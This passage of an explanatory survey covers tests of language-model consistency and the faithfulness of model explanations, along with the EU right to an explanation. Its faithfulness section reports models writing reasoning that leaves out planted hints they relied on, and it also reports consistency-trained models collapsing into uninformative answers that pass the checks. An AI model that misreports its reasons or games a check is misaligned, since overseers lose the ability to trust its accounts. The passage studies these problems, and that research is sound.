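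Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but not after they made the suspect's criminal record worse. Few lawyers would defend that pattern, even though they may disagree about who should get bail.

### The checks one by one

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question in different words. The answers should match if the rewording hasn't changed the meaning. For a negation check, you ask the model for the probability that something will happen and, separately, the probability that it won't. The two should add up to 1.

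Other checks use further rules of probability. The chance that two things both happen should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If a model gives a 0.5 chance of an interest rate cut and a 0.4 chance of a recession if there is a cut, it should give a 0.2 chance of both. Bayes' rule follows from this, because we can work out the chance of both events starting from either one.

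When Fluri and colleagues put such questions to GPT-4, its answers were inconsistent by more than 0.2 in 10.9 per cent of negation tests and 12.5 per cent of paraphrase tests. The figure for Bayes' rule was 58.8 per cent, but the researchers scored that rule more strictly. They took a square root, so a difference of 0.04 between the two products counted as an inconsistency of 0.2.

Consistent preferences are transitive, so a model that chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. If it chooses C over A, its preferences form a cycle, and someone acting on them could lose money. Starting with A, they would pay a little to swap it for C, pay again to swap C for B, and pay a third time to get A back. Three choices made by tossing a coin form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. A low rate of cycles is informative only when compared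 with this 25% baseline.

### Turning a contradiction into a score

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.55 that it won't. Someone who treats these numbers as fair prices will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, and $0.55 for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer spends $1.15 to get $1 back and loses $0.15 whatever happens.

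A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all. A search for sure losses therefore tests all the rules of probability at once. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this result to evaluate models without knowing any outcomes, and to train them.

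The size of the loss depends on the stakes. With tickets worth 100, the buyer would have lost 15. To avoid choosing stakes arbitrarily, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a sure loss exists, but this treats 0.60 and 0.41 as no better than 0.60 and 0.55. Other researchers fix the stakes. Fluri and colleagues measure how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1, which gives 0.15 in the example. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to 1, so the buyer holds half a ticket on each side and loses 0.075. This is also the smallest change that would repair the answers, because lowering both by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475, which add up to 1.

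Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a trader who bets against the model in a market with logarithmic payoffs. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For 0.60 and 0.55, this is about 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for 0.5 and 0.6. Their formula penalises contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.10, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they score about 0.057. That seems reasonable, since the first answer implies an 11 per cent chance that the event won't happen and the second implies a 1 per cent chance.

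### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether these scores could stand in for accuracy. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models, using questions from prediction markets or generated from news articles. All the events had resolved, so they could also compute each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened.

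Less consistent forecasters were generally less accurate. Across all ten checks, the betting score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate. These results come from a small set of forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than giving 50 per cent to every question. They also point out that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

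Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in newer models. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning the stock's return the next day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, more than twice the 0.075 in the worked example. The models' rankings for consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

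These correlations compare different models, so they don't imply that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Extending older work, Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a small gain in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones reduces their total squared error whatever happens. In the example, changing 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.525 and 0.475 reduces the total from 0.4625 to 0.4513 if the event happens, and from 0.5625 to 0.5513 if it doesn't.

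The guarantee covers the set of answers as a whole, so a single answer can get worse. If the event happens, 0.525 is a worse forecast than the original 0.60, and a user may have asked only that question. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that such simple repairs can reduce accuracy. They instead trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, which improved both consistency and accuracy. The reasoning may help because, unlike the numbers alone, it contains evidence about which of two conflicting forecasts deserves more trust.

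### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

The same approach works for preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time. The set of 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

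They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Since choices vary from one attempt to the next, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

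The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices also predicted choices they had held back, and the predictions improved as models became larger. Preference cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. Some of the values looked alarming. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

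In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues argue that the unequal values came largely from how researchers had asked the question.

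Their result is strong evidence against reading the forced choices as a settled ranking of human lives. It doesn't show that the choices were random, and random choices wouldn't have fitted a utility function. A faint association might decide the answer only when the model has to pick a side. The neutral answers are not conclusive either. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring any nationality when asked directly, and developers may well have trained it to do so. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the issue extends beyond GPT-4o. Across 24 models, between 48 and 100 per cent of answers about stated preferences were neutral when the format allowed it, although these included "it depends", which can be a considered position.

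Later experiments have tested whether the preferences extend to new choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 original outcomes into a sequence of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over the same statement at least as often as before. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed this test, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, reached 80.1 per cent. Yet the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared them directly.

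The test is strict, because one small dip in the seven steps counts as a failure. A version's position on the ladder still helped predict choices in about 95 per cent of ladders. The models' choices therefore had a clear direction but lacked the exact order that a single ranking requires. Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54.1 per cent. Both passed more often with reasoning turned on.

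*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also supports the link between capability and consistency. The researchers made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose, so that the choices had consequences. When models chose which questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The evidence was weaker for professional tasks. After the researchers removed models that strongly favoured the first or second position, the correlation was −0.25, too small to distinguish from chance. They prefer to keep those models in, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. But if a model always picks the first option, its choices don't show how it values the options, which is a good reason to leave it out of a study of values.

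A utility function can also fit choices well without predicting much else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices across seven models, but that using the models' preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on how well they performed tasks. Ford, Bahk and colleagues found a different problem in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), when they asked models to estimate in money what a described person would want. If that person would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, they should be willing to pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

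### What agreement leaves open

A model can pass several of these checks by ignoring the question. One that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the paraphrase and negation checks perfectly. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25 and the model would give 0.5 to the two events together. This may partly explain why that check tracked accuracy best. Checks on preferences have the same weakness. A program that always chose the first option alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly.

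A set of answers can also be consistent, detailed and false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. No one can construct a Dutch book against this forecaster, but nearly all the forecasts will be wrong. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes the same fault in explanations. In its experiments on compiler settings, language models often chose settings that worked but gave coherent, mistaken accounts of why they worked.

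Inconsistency can also be interpreted in more than one way. Random variation in answers to the same question explains only a small part of what researchers have found. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95 per cent of the answers were identical all five times. But irrelevant additions to the prompt, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made the model's probabilities less consistent with one another. The inconsistency almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, so the model could produce a consistent set of probabilities but didn't do so across separate conversations.

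Some inconsistency may come from a model taking on different roles. Dragonevskiy shows how this could happen even in a model that predicts its training text perfectly. In the example, two authors wrote equal shares of the text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it, and each writes 80 per cent of the time in a favourite style and the rest in the other's. A user who asks about the claim in the first author's favourite style will get a probability of 0.80 that it will be asserted, and one who asks in the second's will get 0.20. If these were prices for a bet on the claim, a trader could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one for a sure profit. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the inconsistency, since both predictions about the text are already correct.

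Whether inconsistency is a fault depends on what the model is for. A novelist would want characters to disagree, but a patient asking about a drug should get the same facts in any style. Khan and colleagues found that models rated the same cover letters differently when told to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They treat this as instability because they expected people in all three roles to agree about what makes a good letter. Someone who thinks applicants and managers look for different things could call it accurate role-play. The models' inconsistency is harder to defend on a survey of opinions, where changing the order or format of the answer options often shifted their responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

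### Training models on the measure

A model rewarded for consistency may learn the easiest way to pass the checks without otherwise improving. Early attempts to improve consistency without training suggested that gains would be narrow. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation errors fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent of tests, but large paraphrase errors rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers by trading related forecasts against one another. It became more consistent on the checks used for the corrections, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

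Dragonevskiy trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to reduce the profit a trader could make from its answers. On the scale where the worked example scores 0.075, the model's typical negation error fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, its accuracy on chains of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy identified two ways the models had become consistent without being informative. They could give every claim a probability near 0.5, or give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

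Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements known to be true or false largely solved the problem. Eight of ten runs then met the standard for stability, and accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8 per cent, slightly above the 83.2 per cent of models trained without the betting penalty. The penalty for false answers alone did not make answers agree across question formats, so both penalties were needed. Training with both was less reliable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

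Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), forecasting training reduced a model's violations on the betting measure by 15 per cent overall, although its negation errors got worse. Rewarding consistency alone needs more care. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a reward for models that judge whether a case breaks any of several rules. The reward depends on whether a model's overall verdict fits the answers its untrained version gave about each rule separately. Those answers may be wrong, in which case the training would teach the model to agree with its own mistakes. Similar methods can train a model's account of itself to match its behaviour, as in *Self-CTRL* (2026).

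Once developers have trained a model on a check, passing it is weaker evidence of anything else. The correlations between consistency and accuracy came from models that, as far as anyone has reported, had not been trained on these checks. Training a model to pass them could break the correlation, as it did in Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second program to search for new checks that the model is likely to fail.

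### Consistency as a condition for short descriptions

Dragonevskiy proposes that a model understands a set of words if a trader with limited resources cannot make more than a small guaranteed profit from its answers about them. An observer could learn that a model meets this definition without learning why it gives the answers it does. If Leela always gave a board and its rotated copy the same rating, chess players would have one less reason to doubt its ratings, but they would not learn why it rates one move above another.

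An observer can describe a model's answers more briefly if they are consistent. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study form 124,750 pairs. If a model's choices follow one ranking with some noise, an average and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, can replace a list of how often the model prefers one outcome to the other in each pair. De Finetti's theorem gives a similar result for probabilities, because answers are consistent exactly when one distribution can summarise them. This is also why philosophers often treat some degree of coherence as a condition for having beliefs at all.

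Some simple descriptions of a model therefore work only if its answers are consistent. But consistency isn't the same as understanding, and an inconsistent model can sometimes be understood. Someone who knew about the two authors and their styles could predict and explain every answer of the model that learned from them, including the contradictions. Their description would need two sets of opinions and a rule for telling the styles apart, so it would be longer than one set of opinions but much shorter than a list of answers. For a real model, the observer has to find out whether any such description exists. A utility function that fits one set of forced choices is a reasonable first guess, and the observer can use ladders, neutral options and changes of role to test how far it holds.

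## Explanations of single outputs and whether they are true to the model

Suppose a language model reads a patient's records and answers that the patient has heart disease. A doctor who predicted that answer, and who knows the model would repeat it if someone reworded the records, might still want to know why the model gave it. Researchers and developers mainly offer three kinds of explanation.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple model that predicts those answers. The scores come from the simple model. For a medical diagnosis, they might indicate that chest pain counted heavily and cholesterol hardly at all.

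Such scores can mislead when the effect of one part of the input depends on another. Suppose a patient has chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, and either would be enough for the model to diagnose heart disease. A method that only deleted one at a time would score both at zero, because the diagnosis would not change. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that a model may still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling, because it can use what it learned in training.

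The model writes the other two kinds of explanation in ordinary language. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model processes this text as it picks each later token, so the reasoning can affect the answer. A post-hoc explanation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying a one, comes after the answer and cannot have affected it.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

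*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which report what produced the output. In one of its examples, a separate program learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by people, so its explanations are plausible but not necessarily faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model diagnosed heart disease because of a misspelling in the records, a faithful explanation would mention the misspelling, but no doctor would accept that as a reason. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because faithfulness can have legal consequences.

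How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. One full of technical terms may convince a patient even if a doctor can see that its reasoning is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to assess. A doctor could then check whether the evidence in the explanation supports the diagnosis, without assuming that the model used that evidence to reach it. But a hospital deciding whether to trust the model with other patients would need to know what the model had relied on.

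People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a sensible reason for it. An explanation can therefore be sincere and reasonable but still wrong. Researchers can test a model more easily than a person, because they can repeat the same choice many times with the options in a different order.

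### Causes that models leave out

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly and compare them with its explanation, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a cause for its answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test by planting hints in questions for newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint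 in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

Explanations that models give after answering also leave out hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, planted hints in prompts to two openly available Qwen models and then asked each model why it had answered as it did. When the user's opinion about a moral dispute had changed the model's verdict, the smaller model named that opinion as the reason 1 per cent of the time and the larger one never did. For cues in multiple-choice questions, the figures were 9 per cent for the smaller model and 38 per cent for the larger one.

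Naming the hint every time would be no more informative, because a good explanation has to distinguish cases where a cause mattered from cases where it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and attributed every moral verdict to the user's opinion, although removing the opinion would have made little or no difference to half of the verdicts.

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models fall for them less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal. They quote the safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits it had no viable dedicated tests of whether a model's reasoning was faithful.

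Karvonen and colleagues therefore also looked for causes that nobody had planted. They collected 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A second model picked out unexpected behaviour, and an AI agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code didn't produce. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers with these names, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

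When the researchers ran the procedure on a model that writes out its reasoning, they got a result much like the one with the stockings. The model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

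In another example, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as a peacemaker in 29 of 30 answers, and in 27 of them the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the model portrayed the character as a peacemaker in only 3 of 30 answers. Someone checking the reasoning about Wilson for false statements would have missed the problem, because most of it gave no cause for the portrayal, unlike the reasoning about the television shows, which gave the wrong one. Karvonen and colleagues present these as individual examples and don't estimate how common such cases are.

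### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

Another way to test an explanation is to ask how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed versions of the input. Mayne and colleagues measure this property, called counterfactual simulatability, with pairs of similar cases.

The model reads a description of one patient, answers a question about them and explains its answer. The researchers then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two details, such as age. An observer, which in their study is another language model, sees both descriptions and the model's answer for the first patient. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The model then answers the question about the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions against that answer.

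After many such pairs, they compare the observer's accuracy with and without explanations:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent. Errors fall from 30 to 21 in every 100 predictions, so the explanations remove 9 of the 30 errors, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent would give the same score, because it removes 3 of 10 errors. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made the observer less accurate.

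If the second case differs too much from the first, the observer needs information that the explanation could not be expected to contain. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model outputs the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The explanation doesn't help an observer predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that answer depends on the weight the model would give the bill.

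The test also depends on the model reasoning similarly about similar inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Random variation limits the score too. Mayne and colleagues estimate that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8 per cent, because the model sometimes gives a different answer. The model's actual score was 35.6 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

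Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical diagnoses, predictions of people's income and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with normalised gains, averaged over five observers, from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent. Beyond the smallest models, size made no consistent difference, and the gains were 34.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 28.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

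These averages include some bad failures. For the ten models examined, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Across all models, the normalised gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent.

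### Whether the gain comes from the model's own reasons

An explanation can help an observer without being faithful. A model might judge patients by sensible medical criteria and also cite sensible medical criteria in its explanations, without one depending on the other. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If the original explanations helped only because the model knew its own reasons, the replacements should not have helped.

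The normalised gain fell only slightly when a model's own explanations were replaced with those of other models. The largest drop was for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and every family kept at least 88 per cent of its gain. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the drop, because a model's own explanations consistently beat those of other models, even stronger ones. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply by reading the same case and answer.

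Some of the gain also came from correcting the observers' tendency to overestimate how often a small change in the case would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, observers without an explanation predicted a change between 17 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations lowered this to between 12 and 20 per cent.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in a different way and didn't find it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict how edits to a prompt would change the behaviour of one of the two models. A model with special access to its own workings should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did. They caution that an advantage might appear only with more training data, and an earlier study of planted hints did find one with the same two models.

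### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models' explanations help observers predict the unexpected behaviour that their search had uncovered. Explanations from models without special training did not improve the predictions of any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. This seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, but the two studies asked models to explain very different things.

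Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may account for the results. A patient's profile lists a few details, most of them relevant, so an explanation that names the important ones gives the observer a rule to apply to the next patient. In a long conversation, the cause of a strange answer may be a single phrase that the explanation never mentions. It probably also matters that Karvonen and colleagues picked behaviour because it was unexpected, since a sensible-sounding explanation is least likely to be right about behaviour that isn't sensible. If Gemma's explanation for misreading the code had been an arithmetic slip, for example, nobody could have predicted from it that renaming the parameters would fix the problem.

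The observers also answered different questions. Those in Mayne and colleagues' study predicted one answer, while those in the other study judged whether a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Observers couldn't easily dismiss the edits that made little difference, because the AI investigator had considered them promising enough to try.

The two results are compatible because a model's explanations may help people predict its routine classifications but not its odd mistakes. This limits the explanations' value to an auditor, who is often looking for those mistakes.

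The observer's ability also affects the score. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that simpler programs would give to texts, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. They chose the texts so that the programs had labelled half of them correctly and half incorrectly, which meant that an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the category names and had seen no examples of the programs' behaviour. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the programs' mistakes.

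Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. Poché and colleagues suspect that observers mostly solve the task themselves and assume that the program will reach the same answer. The explanations helped more when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The explanations may have added little to what observers already knew, and the researchers don't claim that observers ignored them.

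Poché and colleagues found that hiding the names of the categories, so that the observer has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2" instead of "surgeon" or "dentist", creates another shortcut. They wrote a useless explanation that only gave the hidden name of each category, and it scored higher than every real method of the same type. They recommend including a fake explanation like this as a comparison and using more cases in which the program makes mistakes.

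Mayne and colleagues' measure avoids part of this problem, because an observer's ability to solve the task raises its score both with and without the explanation. But the gain from explanations still varies with the observer. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, removing 34 per cent of its errors. They raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger observer, from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, removing 23 per cent of its errors.

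A model's explanations of its own answers may help people predict those answers less than they help AI observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Across the study's full set of models and questions, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker AI observer and 15 for a stronger one.

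The study is small, and some of the volunteers' confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, it gives a reason not to judge explanations by how well people think they understand them. The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the next question. Other explanations distracted them with details that sounded relevant but didn't determine the model's answer.

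The kind of explanation also affects how well it helps predict a model's other answers, though no kind is always best. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5 mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about a passage after seeing an explanation of the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Chains of thought increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, post-hoc explanations added 3 to 4, and naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

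Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users were more helpful than their chains of thought. They suggest that the useful information may have been harder to find in the chains of thought, which were five times as long. When questions are about a passage, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning can mention facts relevant to the next question. Much of that information isn't specific to one model. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models.

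### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

Developers can try to train models to explain their behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the findings of tens of thousands of investigations into the models' behaviour. The models learned to name causes and to describe prompt edits that would test whether those causes were right. The new explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but made strong observers less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, and strong observers already predicted well from the conversation alone.

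Training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour worked better. They improved on planted hints and on new conversations, where they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8. This may be an easier task, because the question already names a possible cause.

*Self-CTRL* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to make a model's explanations and behaviour agree. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, separately, responds to a request of that type. A program or another judge scores how well the description fits the response. Training can then reward the model for describing its behaviour more accurately, which leaves the behaviour as it is, or for behaving more like its description.

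In a simple experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and chance of landing heads. For half the coins, the model also learned to state that chance. For the others, it saw only flips. It could imitate these coins too, but its statements about most of them were less accurate than if it had given the average chance for every coin. The researchers then rewarded it for stating chances that matched its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, its statements became nearly as accurate as those of a model that had learned from the correct chances for the other 90.

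The same method improved descriptions of when a model refuses requests. With the new descriptions, a separate model's success in predicting refusals rose from 36 to 92 per cent. When the researchers instead trained the model's behaviour to fit the descriptions, its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent, and it did not refuse substantially more harmless ones.

These descriptions cover types of request, so they don't explain why the model refused a particular one. The reward also depends on whether a description predicts the model's behaviour, which it can do without naming the cause. Suppose a model's description of itself is that it refuses requests containing the word "bomb", and in the test all of the dangerous requests and none of the harmless ones contain that word. The description would score perfectly even if the model was responding to the request's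 purpose. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to try a dangerous request without the word and a harmless one with it.

### What the law asks for

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The company said only that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

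The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the process that produced the decision. A reasonable account of how lenders usually assess customers would not be enough, even if it convinced the customer.

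The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so that the person can contest the decision. The Court ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. An explanation can be easy to understand without being plausible. A customer might understand that her address had counted against her and still think it a bad reason to refuse her a phone.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to the customer, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year for comparison. The Court of Justice suggested that the Austrian court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficiently clear, one that told the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The company would also have to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one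 it had shown her. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The suggested information resembles the changed cases in a simulatability test, except that the company supplies the results and the customer doesn't have to predict them. It can also be true but incomplete. If the company tells a customer that a higher income would have changed the decision, she still doesn't know whether her address counted too, and the Court requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used.

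The case didn't involve explanations written by a language model. A lender that used a language model to make decisions would have little reason to assume that the model's explanation described how it actually made them. The lender could instead run an application many times with one detail changed, and tell the customer how often the decision changed.

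## Finding the causes of behaviour inside the network

A lender can test whether one detail of an application affects its model's decision by changing that detail and rerunning the model. The test doesn't show how the model gets from the details to the decision. Researchers investigate this by making the same kind of change inside the network.

Researchers apply a causal standard, under which a part of a network explains an output if changing that part changes the output in the way the explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues' *Polymer* experiment met this standard, because the year in the model's output changed as their account predicted.

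Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a causal explanation should identify what made a difference to the outcome, show what would have happened if things had been different, and allow some control.

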